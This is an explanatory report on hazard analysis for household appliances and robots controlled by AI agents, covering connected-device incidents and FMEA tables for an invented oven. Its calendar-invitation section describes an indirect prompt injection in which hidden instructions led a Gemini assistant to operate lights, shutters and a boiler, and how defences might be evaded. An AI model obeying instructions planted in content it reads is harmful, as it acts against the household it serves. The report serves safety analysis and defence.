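# Hazard analysis for household products controlled by AI agents

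## How AI agents came to control household products, and what hazard analysis is

Household products have had automatic controls for about a century. A thermostat switches a heater, a timer ends a wash cycle, and a small processor inside an appliance runs a program that an engineer wrote. From the mid-2010s, manufacturers connected many of these products to the internet, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant let people operate them by speaking. These assistants matched each spoken request to one of a fixed set of commands. Since 2025, Amazon and Google have been replacing them with assistants that run on large language models, which can interpret a loosely worded request and act on it in several steps. Robotics firms have also begun taking customer orders for home robots whose movements are controlled by trained models.

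Hazard analysis, which is much older, is the work of finding out, before a product goes on sale, how it could hurt someone or damage something, and writing down what the design must do to prevent that. Engineers developed it for aircraft, weapons and chemical plants, whose controllers followed rules that people had written. A learned controller is a model whose behaviour comes from training, so it has no such rules to inspect. Its output controls actuators, the parts that act on the world, such as motors, heating elements, valves and locks.

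### Three routes from a model to an actuator

The most common arrangement is an assistant that sends commands to smart-home devices. One example is Home Assistant, open-source software that runs on a small computer in the home and connects devices from many manufacturers. Its published documentation describes the process. If a resident says the living room is cold, the software sends those words to a language model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model returns a tool call, such as the command HassTurnOn with "heater" as the name and "living room" as the area. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists these commands. The software checks the parameters against the tool's declared format, sends the command to the device and returns the result to the model, which can then make another call. In Home Assistant's sample code for developers,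 this cycle runs at most ten times before the spoken answer.

Each tool also carries four labels to help the model decide when to call it. They record whether the tool only reads, whether it can alter or remove something existing, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside Home Assistant. A tool without labels is treated as the least safe case on all four, which is a sensible default for software. But no label records whether the device can burn or crush someone, and the same command turns on a lamp or a heater.

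Alexa+, Amazon's new assistant, works similarly. Amazon groups the systems, programming interfaces and instructions for one type of task into an "expert". Through these experts, Alexa+ connects to products from companies such as Philips Hue, which makes lights, and Roborock, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. The assistant opened to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Nine months after Alexa+ launched, Amazon counted tens of millions of customers and tens of thousands of connected services and devices, and Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists smart-home control among the everyday uses.

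*I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) reports that Google's counterpart, Gemini for Home, was still in early access in December 2026 but already ran on every Google-brand speaker. Households can choose whether to switch for now, but they cannot switch back. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) says Google will retire the old assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, after which every home that keeps Google's voice control will be using a language model.

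A household can also connect a general chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to its appliances. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes this link, which is named after a common protocol for giving models access to tools. By default, the connection offers every set of tools, including one that can perform any action in the system, but it then requires an administrator's account. The owner can offer fewer sets or make the link read-only. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool, unless the owner has chosen to always allow that tool. The built-in voice route lets the model control only the devices that the owner has opened to it, and does not let it perform administrative tasks.

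In another arrangement, a language-model agent calls a robot's motion commands. The agent picks a command such as "clean the kitchen" or "return to the dock", and the robot's own navigation software plans the path and drives the wheels. Open-source agents can already do this. SwitchBot, a maker of smart-home devices, has launched a hub that can run the open-source agent OpenClaw, and TWICE reports that owners can talk to the agent through up to 50 chat apps while it operates devices in Home Assistant, Apple Home and Google Home. Home Assistant includes robot vacuum cleaners among its devices, with commands to start, pause and dock them. Alexa+ can also start a Roborock, so there is no sharp line between this arrangement and a voice assistant. Unlike a command to a lamp, which has one known effect, a command to a robot starts a movement that depends on what is on the floor, and this difference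 matters for safety.

A vision-language-action model does not use a list of commands. It takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and directly produces many small movements a second, each depending on the latest image. Google DeepMind named this type of model in 2023 with a robot model called RT-2. The closest household product is NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, but its controller has a different design. 1X (2026) describes it as a video model trained on internet footage and then tuned on data from robots. In both designs, a trained network determines how the arm moves, and engineers cannot list the possible movements in advance.

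NEO had probably not reached paying customers by early November 2026. It costs $20,000 with priority delivery, and The Robot Report says it should open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, with a remote human operator guiding it through chores it has not learned. The first year's production sold out within five days of the launch in October 2025, but the early robots from the factory went to 1X's own research and internal home tests, as Oitzman reports. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the company's target for first deliveries. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". The headline of a Russian article, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), announces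 that humanoids have at last reached people's flats, but the article describes a robot that is on sale, which does not show that any have been delivered, and that an operator steers with a virtual-reality headset.

Robots' limited skill is a large part of the delay across the industry. NEO's hands can sense touch and limit their force, but Vargas (2026) judged in July, in *Home robots can already walk*, that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027. Lambert (2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the reasons in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

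One product can also combine several arrangements. Koetsier describes a video in which a detached NEO head on a shelf, asked to pick a film, operates the television and starts one. Employees of 1X already use such heads to run their homes. A complete NEO could therefore move its own arms, operate other companies' appliances and hand control to a remote human operator. An analyst who studies only the robot's arms will miss hazards from the appliances it controls, such as an oven.

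### Four layers, and where the protection sits

It helps to divide such a product into four layers. An electric room heater controlled by a voice assistant can illustrate them.

- **Materials:** the heater's plastic casing softens when it gets too hot, and so does whatever stands against it.
- **Actuators:** the relay, an electrically operated switch, welds shut, and the heating element stays on.
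- **Network:** the command to switch off never arrives because the Wi-Fi has dropped out.
- **Learned behaviour:** the model takes "it's freezing in here" as a request for heat when the speaker was complaining about an open window.

Conventional protection sits mostly in or near the actuators. A thermostat switches the heating element off when the air at its sensor reaches the set temperature. A thermal fuse permanently breaks the element's supply circuit at a fixed temperature, and no command can close the circuit again. A firmware limit is a rule in the appliance's built-in software, such as one that refuses a target above 30 °C or switches the element off after four hours. An emergency stop, found on some mowers and robots, is a button that cuts power to the moving parts.

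These devices work no matter what the language model does. A thermal fuse opens at the same temperature whether a child, a timer or a model error turned the heater on. But each device responds to a single quantity, which engineers chose with particular faults in mind. A firmware limit has a further weakness because the manufacturer can usually change it over the network. An emergency stop needs someone in the room who is awake, tall enough to reach it and aware that something is wrong.

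Suppose a family driving home in winter asks the assistant, by phone, to warm the house. A rack of laundry stands a hand's width from the heater. The assistant turns the heater on, and because the room is cold, the thermostat keeps the element running. A sleeve slips against the grille and begins to scorch, but the thermal fuse is inside the casing, away from the grille, and stays too cool to cut the power. The relay, the Wi-Fi and the model have all worked as intended, but the house may still catch fire. Harm that arises from two or more layers together, sometimes with no broken part, is called a cross-layer failure.

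A plug-in timer would have turned on the same heater beside the same laundry, but a language model can create such hazards more often and in more varied ways. A person who sets a timer chooses the appliance and the hour and has usually looked at the room, whereas a language model infers the appliance and the hour from a vague sentence. It can do so at any time, for any heater, oven or lock in the house.

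### Harm, hazard, risk and safeguard

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in fixed senses. The usual reference is ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, wrote for committees that draft safety standards. In the guide, *harm* is injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition does not list pets separately, so an analyst of household products should add injury to animals. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether anyone could still avoid or limit the harm. The guide does not define *safeguard*. Its nearest term is "risk reduction measure", which is any action or means that eliminates a hazard or reduces a risk, such as a thermal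 fuse or a speed limit.

The guide's definition of a hazard is very wide. It includes every heating element, because a heating element is always a potential source of harm, and a design rule can't forbid heating elements altogether. It is more useful here to define a hazard as a state of the product that can lead to harm in bad enough circumstances. For example, a heater running with fabric against its grille is a hazard, and the fire that could result is the harm. Whether the hazard leads to the harm depends on the fabric, the hour and who is at home, none of which the manufacturer controls. The manufacturer does have some control over the product's state, which is a good reason to focus the analysis on it.

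A hazard analysis produces a list of such states, the ways each could come about, and requirements that someone can test. A few lines for the heater might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater runs with fabric against the grille | Remote command to an empty room; laundry nearby | No fabric touching the grille exceeds 100 °C | Drape a towel over the heater and run it at full power until the temperature settles |
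| Heater stays on after an "off" command | Welded relay; lost message | Heating stops within 10 seconds, or an alarm sounds | Hold the relay closed; cut the Wi-Fi in mid-command |
| Heater starts in the wrong room | Two devices with similar names; vague request | No remote start unless someone has armed the heater by hand that day | Send several hundred ambiguous requests to an unarmed heater |

Each entry in the last column must be something a tester can measure, which rules out "The assistant shall use the heater safely." A tester can check the first row in an afternoon with a towel and a thermometer. The third row doesn't depend on predicting the model's behavior, because a button on the heater makes a wrong guess harmless. Designers can often add a safeguard like this, but it makes the product less convenient. The family in the car would have had to arm the heater before leaving, though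 at least they would have seen the laundry then.

Analysts fill in such a table mainly by using two methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part can fail and what happens as a result, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how each command could be unsafe and why a controller might give it.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Factories have used powerful robots for decades, and much of the safety comes from the workplace around them. A fence or a light beam keeps people away from the arm, and workers are trained. A specialist firm, called the integrator, assesses each installation before it starts, and someone on site has the authority to shut it down. If the owner replaces the controller, the installation must be assessed again.

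A home has none of this. Google describes the home as a place where people move around while getting things done and where several people will use the assistant. Some are children who can talk to a speaker but cannot read a warning label. NEO is supposed to open the door to visitors, who have never seen the manual. A dog may lie down in the path of a mower. Toys, charging cables and school bags can end up on the floor during the day, so a test in a tidy laboratory kitchen covers only a small part of the conditions the robot will encounter.

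A household has no safety officer, and one of its members does the system integrator's job without knowing it. Whoever connects the heater to the voice assistant, gives a chat assistant the full set of tools or ticks "always allow" is deciding which controller may operate which actuator. The resulting combination of hub, model and appliance may exist in no other house, and no manufacturer has tested it. Even a routine upgrade changes it. When Grush moved a whole household to Gemini for Home, which takes a single change to the account, one generic smart plug stopped working and an older JBL display stayed on the previous assistant, so two controllers now serve the same rooms. A plug that stops working is a nuisance if it powers a lamp, but more serious if it powers the pump that keeps a cellar dry.

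Manufacturers of household products have the advantage that some of their machines, such as vacuum cleaners, can be light, slow and weak. These need less protection around them than an industrial arm, which must be strong to be useful. This helps little with ovens, heaters and locks, where the danger is heat or a door that will not open, and it helps less as humanoids become strong enough to carry a full pan of hot water.

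Analysts therefore have to assess a product whose controller nobody fully specified. The product operates in unsupervised surroundings, and its worst outcomes may occur without any part breaking. FMEA, STPA and the product standards all predate this situation, and it is an open question whether they catch cross-layer failures before someone gets hurt.

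## What incidents with connected devices show

The family with the heater and the laundry is an invented example, but real connected products have already moved or heated up when nobody in the house wanted them to. Journalists, researchers and manufacturers have described four cases from 2025 and 2026, involving a mower, a vacuum cleaner, a bed and a voice assistant, in enough detail to follow each one from its first cause to the person in danger. Nobody was seriously injured, and three of the cases were demonstrations.

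### A mower under a stranger's control

*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes a test in which Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, drove a Yarbo yard robot over the internet towards the reporter, who was lying on the ground in the United States. The robot weighs about 200 pounds (90 kg), drives on tank treads and works with several attachments, including a snowblower, a trimmer and a mower with ten blades. Its owner had agreed to the test. The blades were off, and the robot was reversing so that its treads would reach Hollister first. It climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned the reporter down before Makris drove it away.

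Each Yarbo robot kept a connection open to the company's servers so that staff could diagnose faults remotely, and every robot had the same administrator password. If an owner changed the password, the next firmware update restored the old one. Yarbo's cloud service also did not check whether the sender of a command was authorized to access the robot, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Anyone who could reach one robot could therefore reach them all. Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide, while Kaspersky's *Yarbo’s robot mower* (2026) gives a figure of 6,000.

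In the actuator layer, the motors responded to whoever held the controls, and nothing on the robot stopped it when it ran into a person. Kaspersky, a security company, concludes that the robot has no hardwired protection against obstacles, but the test shows only that one robot, reversing under remote control, did not stop for a person behind it. It might perform better when it drives forwards on its own. But an intruder can choose the mode, so a hazard analysis has to assume the worse one.

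The robot has a large red emergency-stop button, but Makris says that after someone presses it, an intruder can send a command that releases the machine. Hollister reports this as Makris's claim, and the two do not seem to have tested it. If Makris is right, the button only sends a request to the same computer that the intruder controls, so a single intrusion defeats both the normal controls and the safeguard against their misuse, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A button that physically breaks the motor circuit and can only be reset by hand at the machine would not have this problem.

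The robot's autonomous navigation played no part in the danger, because Makris's on-screen joystick had replaced it. Matt Petach, a retired network architect who owned the robot and had lent it, compared its poor security to a chainsaw with no handguard and no brake. The comparison is a good one because the check on who may send commands to a machine like this is a safety part.

Yarbo's customer support at first told Makris that the remote access was safe. After publication, a co-founder accepted the core findings and apologised. Yarbo temporarily shut down the remote diagnostic connections, reset the passwords and told owners that they could keep the robot offline without losing their warranty (Yarbo, 2026). Later updates replaced the shared passwords with separate credentials for each robot, and users can now send commands only to robots that they own or that someone has shared with them.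 Yarbo plans to make remote access something owners choose to install. Makris had not yet been able to check the first fixes when The Verge (2026) reported on them, and in July Kaspersky still found it unclear whether Yarbo had fixed every vulnerability.

All of these changes are to the network layer. Yarbo's three security notices do not mention the emergency stop or what the robot does when it runs into someone. If an attacker finds another way to gain access, or a faulty update sends the wrong command, there will be as little to stop the 200-pound robot as before.

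### The same weakness in a vacuum cleaner

Three months earlier, Sammy Azdoufal had wanted to steer a new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal works on AI strategy for a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional. With the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and wrote an app that communicated with them in the same way. The servers accepted the digital key to his own robot for everyone else's robots too. In a live demonstration described in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

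How much he could do with them is less certain. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, and he correctly found that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left and retrieved an accurate floor plan of the home. Azdoufal says he could also drive the robots and see and hear through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked that kind of access by the day of the demonstration, so the reporter did not see anyone else's robot move.

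DJI's servers had the same gap as Yarbo's: they checked that Azdoufal was a customer but not which robot was his. Encryption made no difference, because it protects messages from outsiders and the servers had already accepted him as a customer. The two cases differ in the actuator. A vacuum cleaner is low and weak, but a stranger who drives one can still trip somebody or frighten a pet. According to The Verge, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in 2024, chased pets with them and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. A flaw that exposes a floor plan on one product can let a stranger crush someone with another, so nobody can rate a network weakness without knowing which motors and heaters it gives access to. DJI's servers also show how one weakness can spread across product types, from vacuum cleaners to power stations, which are large batteries that may be running someone's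 fridge.

DJI repaired the servers in two steps, on 8 and 10 February 2026. The first repair missed some of them. DJI told The Verge that the problem was solved, but the demonstration about half an hour later showed that it was not. DJI and Azdoufal also disagree about who found the flaw. DJI says that its own review found it in late January and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. DroneDJ (2026) reports both this account and Azdoufal's. Azdoufal doubts DJI's version. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

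DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists certificates for the Romo under two European security standards, ETSI EN 303 645 and EN 18031, and a top "Diamond" rating from UL Solutions, an American testing company. DJI does not say whether it obtained them before or after the repair, so the case does not prove that the assessors overlooked the flaw. However, the fault was on a server rather than in the robot the customer buys, which is a reason to ask what such certificates cover.

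Similar reports continued in 2026. In July, Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, described a cloud weakness in Shark vacuum cleaners that affected millions of devices and that the maker had not yet repaired. Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reports that researchers found 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, a maker of robot mowers, in September. Some allowed remote control of a machine, and about 337,000 accounts could be retrieved. Such flaws are also getting easier to find. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge exploit them, and Azdoufal did so by accident. Analysts who rated this kind of intrusion as unlikely because it required an expert with a motive should reassess it.

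### A bed that lost its server

The third case, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), involved no intruder. AWS rents out the computers on which many other companies run their products. Part of it began to fail late in the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time. The disruption ended at 2:20 the next afternoon, more than 14 hours later, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The cause was a race condition, a defect that appears only when two automated processes finish in the wrong order. InfoQ (2025) explains that the defect had gone unnoticed in the system that manages the internet addresses of one of Amazon's databases. When it was triggered, other services could no longer find the database.

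Eight Sleep was among the affected companies. It sells the Pod, a mattress cover priced at $2,000 and up that heats or cools each side of the bed and, in some versions, raises the sleeper's back. Owners set both through an app that worked only through Eight Sleep's servers, so when the servers went down, the beds stayed as they were. *Eight Sleep adds ‘outage mode’ to smart beds* (Weatherbed) collected complaints of beds stuck hot or stuck upright, and a reviewer at The Verge woke up in one that would not lie flat. One owner woke too warm and repeatedly tapped the side of the bed to cool it, with no effect. The tap controls apparently depended on the servers too, which few owners would guess about controls on the bed itself.

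In the most alarming complaint, a Reddit user wrote that one side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not cool down. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is plausible, because Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025) gives 110 °F as the top of the bed's ordinary range. A heating element that reaches its highest permitted temperature has not failed, so a thermal fuse set to catch overheating would not have opened.

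That temperature is harmless for a few minutes but may not be over a whole night. ISO 13732-1, an international standard on burns from hot surfaces, puts the burn threshold at 43 °C for skin that stays in contact for eight hours or more. A sheet and pyjamas reduce the contact, and most people would wake up and move. Somebody who has drunk heavily or taken a sleeping pill might not, and neither might a person whose diabetes has dulled the feeling in their feet. The accounts of the outage describe lost sleep and discomfort, not burns. Still, the conditions for a cross-layer failure were all present: the connection was lost, the heater kept following its last command, and a warm surface stayed against skin for longer than anyone had intended.

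The bed had no explicit rule for losing contact with its server, so it carried on with what it was doing. That is reasonable for a thermostat in a cold house, where pipes could freeze if the heater switched itself off, but not for a heated surface under a sleeping person. The right response can also differ between parts of the same bed. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* mentions a woman who unplugged hers. Unplugging the bed stops the heating at once, but a motorised base usually holds its position without power, so a person stuck upright would have stayed upright.

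Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised the same day, and by Tuesday the company had begun releasing an "outage mode" that lets the app control the bed over Bluetooth. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that an earlier outage had affected a user by June of that year, and owners had been asking for offline control for several years. The fix took about a day once the company decided to make it, so difficulty probably did not cause the delay.

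In the finished version, described in Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, a bed that loses Wi-Fi for five minutes switches to local control automatically. If the company's cloud fails, its incident team switches the affected beds over, so the safeguard depends on staff noticing and acting in the same situation that caused the original trouble. Local control also helps only someone who is awake. A bed that lowered its own temperature after half an hour without contact would protect a person who slept through the outage.

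The Pod's Autopilot feature adjusts the temperature during the night. If the 110 °F report is accurate, Autopilot may have chosen that setting before the connection dropped, but there is no evidence either way. Everything else in the case would also have happened with a bed that used a simple timer.

### A calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

In the fourth case, a learned controller did cause the movement. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested assistants built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. They sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions to the assistant hidden in its text. When the user later asked about the week's appointments, the assistant turned off lights, opened the window shutters and switched on the water boiler in a Tel Aviv flat.

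In this method, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that a model will read, and the model follows them. It works because a language model receives the owner's request and the text of the invitation as one sequence of words, with no dependable way to distinguish instructions from information. The attacker needs only an email address to send the invitation to, not the owner's password or access to the home network.

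The command to the boiler came from the owner's own assistant, through the owner's own account, and was one the owner had allowed the assistant to give, so nothing looked wrong from the device's side. The repairs that Yarbo and DJI made would not have stopped it, because they check that the sender is entitled to operate the device, and the assistant was. A safeguard against this command would have to check whether anybody in the house wanted the boiler on.

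The study demonstrated 14 scenarios. Most had digital effects, such as spam, theft of information from emails or an unwanted video stream, and a few reached devices in the home. The researchers then rated the threats they had identified by likelihood and by severity for the user, and classed 73% as high or critical. This figure reflects expert judgement of a list the researchers drew up themselves, mostly of privacy and fraud threats, and does not measure how many attacks would succeed or hurt somebody.

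The boiler probably posed little danger, since a working thermostat limits the water temperature. Shutters that open while a family is away are more likely to attract burglars than to injure anyone. But the assistant would have sent much the same command to a fan heater with a towel over it, which could start a fire. The researchers used the devices that were in the flat, so their tests show little about the worst the method could do in another home.

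The researchers told Google in February 2025, six months before they published. Google said it knew of no malicious use, and it introduced several defences sooner than planned. Trained classifiers look for suspicious instructions in emails, invitations and documents before the assistant acts on them, and the assistant asks the user to confirm certain sensitive actions. The researchers rated the threats again with defences in place and lowered the risk ratings to between very low and medium.

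A classifier is another trained model, so an attack worded in a new way may get past it. A request for confirmation does not depend on recognising the attack, provided that ordinary software outside the language model enforces it. But someone who has approved twenty harmless requests that week may approve the next one without reading it.

### Ovens that came on at night, and a lawsuit about force

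Some incidents are more informative about the actuator than about what triggered it. In August 2019, Ashley Carman reported in The Verge that at least three June ovens, which are countertop ovens that can be controlled from an app, had turned on overnight and heated to 400 °F (about 200 °C) or more while their owners slept. June blamed user error and suggested that people had accidentally started the ovens from their phones, but the owners were not convinced.

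The fire risk hardly depends on who was right, because an accidental touch, a software fault and a language model that misunderstood a sentence would all have sent the same preheat command, and the oven would have started heating in each case. It let a remote command start several hours of heating with nobody in the kitchen and no food inside. June promised an update that would let owners turn off remote preheating, and said that later the oven would check for food and shut itself off if it found none. This check would make the oven's camera and trained food-recognition model, originally included to help with cooking, part of the safeguard. A button for arming the oven by hand, like the one proposed for the heater, would be better because it would work even when the camera is dirty.

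Humanoid robots raise the question of how much force a controller should be able to use. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that one of them malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company dismissed him days after he raised his concerns. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

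A hazard analysis should not count these allegations as incidents, but they do point to something any maker can measure before sale, which is the hardest blow the robot can deliver. Its top speed, moving mass and motor torque set that limit, whatever its controller has learned. If the blow can break bone, safety depends on the controller never ordering it, and nobody can yet guarantee that for a trained network. Motors too weak to break bone would limit the worst error to a bruise, but the robot could also carry less.

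### What the record leaves out

A learned controller clearly caused the dangerous command in only one of the four main cases, the calendar invitation. A person controlled the device in the Yarbo test and in Azdoufal's project, and the beds kept running on their last setting. The record so far is mostly about connected products rather than AI. It is still useful for analysing AI products, because a language model's commands travel through the same servers to the same motors, and any safeguard that fails to stop a stranger's command would also be missing when a model makes a mistake. The record offers very little evidence on how often models will make mistakes.

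The Yarbo, Romo and Gemini cases were also demonstrations by people who wanted the flaws repaired. They prove that a chain of events is possible, but not how often anyone triggers it outside a demonstration. The Eight Sleep outage and the hijacking of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners affected people who had not agreed to take part in a test, as did the June oven preheats, if the owners' accounts are right.

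Nobody counts such events systematically. Two public collections come closest, and both depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, and its entry for the Eight Sleep outage consists of news articles and a post by the company's chief executive. The other collection belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) carries a summary written by an AI, counts the mower as an AI system because it navigates by itself, and classifies the danger to a person as a harm that had already occurred. It also wrongly describes the researcher as lying in the mower's path. The researcher was in Germany, and the reporter was under the treads. Adding up entries like these would not give a rate of AI accidents.

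Reporters also choose striking incidents. A hacked mower makes headlines in several languages, while a fire brigade may record a curtain scorched by a heater that an assistant switched on as an electrical fire, without mentioning the command. Makers hold the logs that could link the command to the fire, and legal reporting duties cover only some of these events. Incident reports also don't show how many heaters are controlled by an assistant, how many are on a timer, or how many hours each kind runs, so they can't establish which kind is more dangerous.

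This probably explains why the record contains so little about the materials layer. No case here began with a softened casing or a piece of cloth in the wrong place, though ordinary heaters start fires this way. It is more likely that nobody has looked for such failures in connected devices than that they never occur. We also cannot tell from these cases whether FMEA or STPA would have caught the problems beforehand, since any chain of events is easy to write down once it has happened.

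The table sets the cases against the four layers. A dash means that the accounts give the layer no clear part.

| Case | Materials | Actuators | Network | Learned behaviour | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo mower, 2026 | – | Treads kept driving against a body; emergency stop reversible by command, according to Makris | Shared password; no check on who owned the robot | – | Demonstration with consent |
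| DJI Romo, 2026 | – | Wheels open to remote driving, according to Azdoufal | One customer's key opened other customers' devices | – | Accidental discovery, then demonstration |
| Eight Sleep Pod, 2025 | Warm surface against skin for hours | Heater and base held their last setting | Cloud outage; no local control | Unclear: Autopilot may have chosen the setting | Real event |
| Gemini and the boiler, 2025 | – | Boiler and shutters obeyed a valid command | Carried the command correctly | Model followed instructions hidden in an invitation | Demonstration |
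| June oven, 2019 | – | Heated for hours while empty | Accepted a remote start with nobody present, according to June | – | Owners' reports; cause disputed |
| Figure humanoid, 2025 | – | Force sufficient to fracture a skull | – | Unclear | Allegation in a lawsuit, which Figure denies |

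## Analysing the product part by part with FMEA

A manufacturer that analysed only the physical product would have missed the causes of most of these incidents. DJI's flaw was on its servers, the beds stopped responding because of a fault at another company, and the command to the boiler came from a calendar invitation. Any hazard analysis therefore starts with the system boundary, a written decision about what the analysis covers, and nobody writes requirements or tests for anything outside that boundary.

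### Drawing the boundary

For an appliance that a language model controls, the boundary has to include the cloud model, even if another company runs it, because that company can replace the model overnight without touching the appliance. The boundary also has to include the maker's remote access, which is how Makris reached the Yarbo robots. It has to include other devices in the home if the same assistant controls them, since an assistant that can mute the smoke alarm makes the oven more dangerous. Finally, it has to include foreseeable misuse, meaning what people will predictably do despite the manual, such as keeping baking trays in the oven.

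Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells such reviews, makes a similar argument about the batteries of home robots. It recommends looking beyond the robot to the heat load on the wall socket and the place where the robot charges. It also expects a child to bump into the robot, or somebody to knock it off a step or spill a drink on it. Many makers of hoverboards and e-bikes did not expect water to get into their batteries, and water became a leading cause of failures, including fires.

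A staff report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), proposes four screening questions that help to find the boundary:

- Does the product have AI components?
- What can they do?
- How do they affect consumers, including through interactions that the maker can foresee?
- When the AI learns, is the next version still safe and reliable?

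The Commission itself neither reviewed nor accepted the report, so the questions bind nobody. They are still a good way to begin.

The example from here on is an invented countertop oven. It has an 1,800 W heating element, a firmware limit of 250 °C, a thermal fuse that opens at 300 °C, a camera inside and a Wi-Fi connection. A language-model agent in the cloud reads the household's messages and recipes, and can set the temperature and start or stop the oven. An oven is a realistic example because it can cause a fire, and *RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) found fire among the three most frequent hazards in 6,874 US product recalls from 2000 to 2024, with the strongest links to electrical goods and home appliances.

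The oven has two trained models, the agent and the software that recognises food in the camera's pictures, so the answer to the first question is yes. Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, working with CPSC staff, suggested a general test in which a product is capable of AI if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. An app-controlled oven with an ordinary thermostat has all four, so nearly every connected appliance would pass the test. Assessing the extra products takes some time, but when screening, it is safer to include a product wrongly than to miss one.

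The second question matters more here because the agent can switch on 1,800 W of heat with nobody in the kitchen, and some of the text it reads comes from strangers. For the third, the analyst has to consider people in the household such as a toddler at the door handle, a teenager on the bus asking for pizza, or someone who stores things in the oven. The fourth applies even though the oven does not learn from its owner, because the agent's behaviour can change whenever its provider installs a new model. The CPSC staff listed updates over the network among their concerns.

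### Filling in the table

FMEA, which aerospace engineers were using by the 1960s, works upwards from the parts. The international standard for it is IEC 60812, and BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) is the British edition. Under the standard, a team first sets the scope, boundaries and scenarios, and decides how to judge which failures need treatment. It then divides the product into elements and writes down what each one must do and how well. A failure mode is a way an element can stop doing that. For each failure mode, the team records how to detect it, the existing controls, its local effects, its effects on the whole product, and its possible causes. The team then ranks the failure modes and chooses actions.

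One example is the oven's relay, which switches the heating element. Its function is to cut the current when the firmware signals it to, and one of its failure modes is that the contacts weld together. The local effect is that the current keeps flowing. The final effect is that the oven heats past its target temperature until the thermal fuse opens.

IEC 60812 covers hardware, software, human action and the interfaces between them, and one of its examples is a coffee-maker. But it is a generic standard and gives no specific guidance for safety, so the oven's maker has to decide how severe a burnt hand is compared with a kitchen fire.

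Five rows for the oven might look like this. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection, and the scores are invented.

| Layer | Part and function | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Detection | Action | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Relay: switches the element | Contacts weld shut after years of sparking | Element stays on until the fuse opens at 300 °C; baking paper may catch fire first | Alarm when the temperature passes its target | Fit a second relay in series | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |
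| Materials | Door seal: keeps hot air in | Seal hardens and cracks with heat | Escaping air heats the handle, which burns a hand | Owner may notice slow preheating | Use a tougher seal; move the handle away from the gap | 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 |
| Network | Wi-Fi link: carries commands | Router restarts and "stop" never arrives | Food burns in an empty kitchen and may start a fire | App shows the oven as offline | Give every start command an end time, which the oven keeps by itself | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |
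| Learned behaviour | Camera software: recognises food and judges when it is done | Takes raw chicken in a dark marinade for cooked; few such pictures in training | Oven stops early and somebody gets food poisoning | Cook may cut the meat open | Require a probe thermometer for meat | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 |
| Learned behaviour | Agent: turns a recipe into a temperature | Sets 230 °C when the recipe means 230 °F (110 °C) | Food chars and smokes; the 250 °C limit allows it | App shows the target | Convert units in ordinary software outside the model | 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 |

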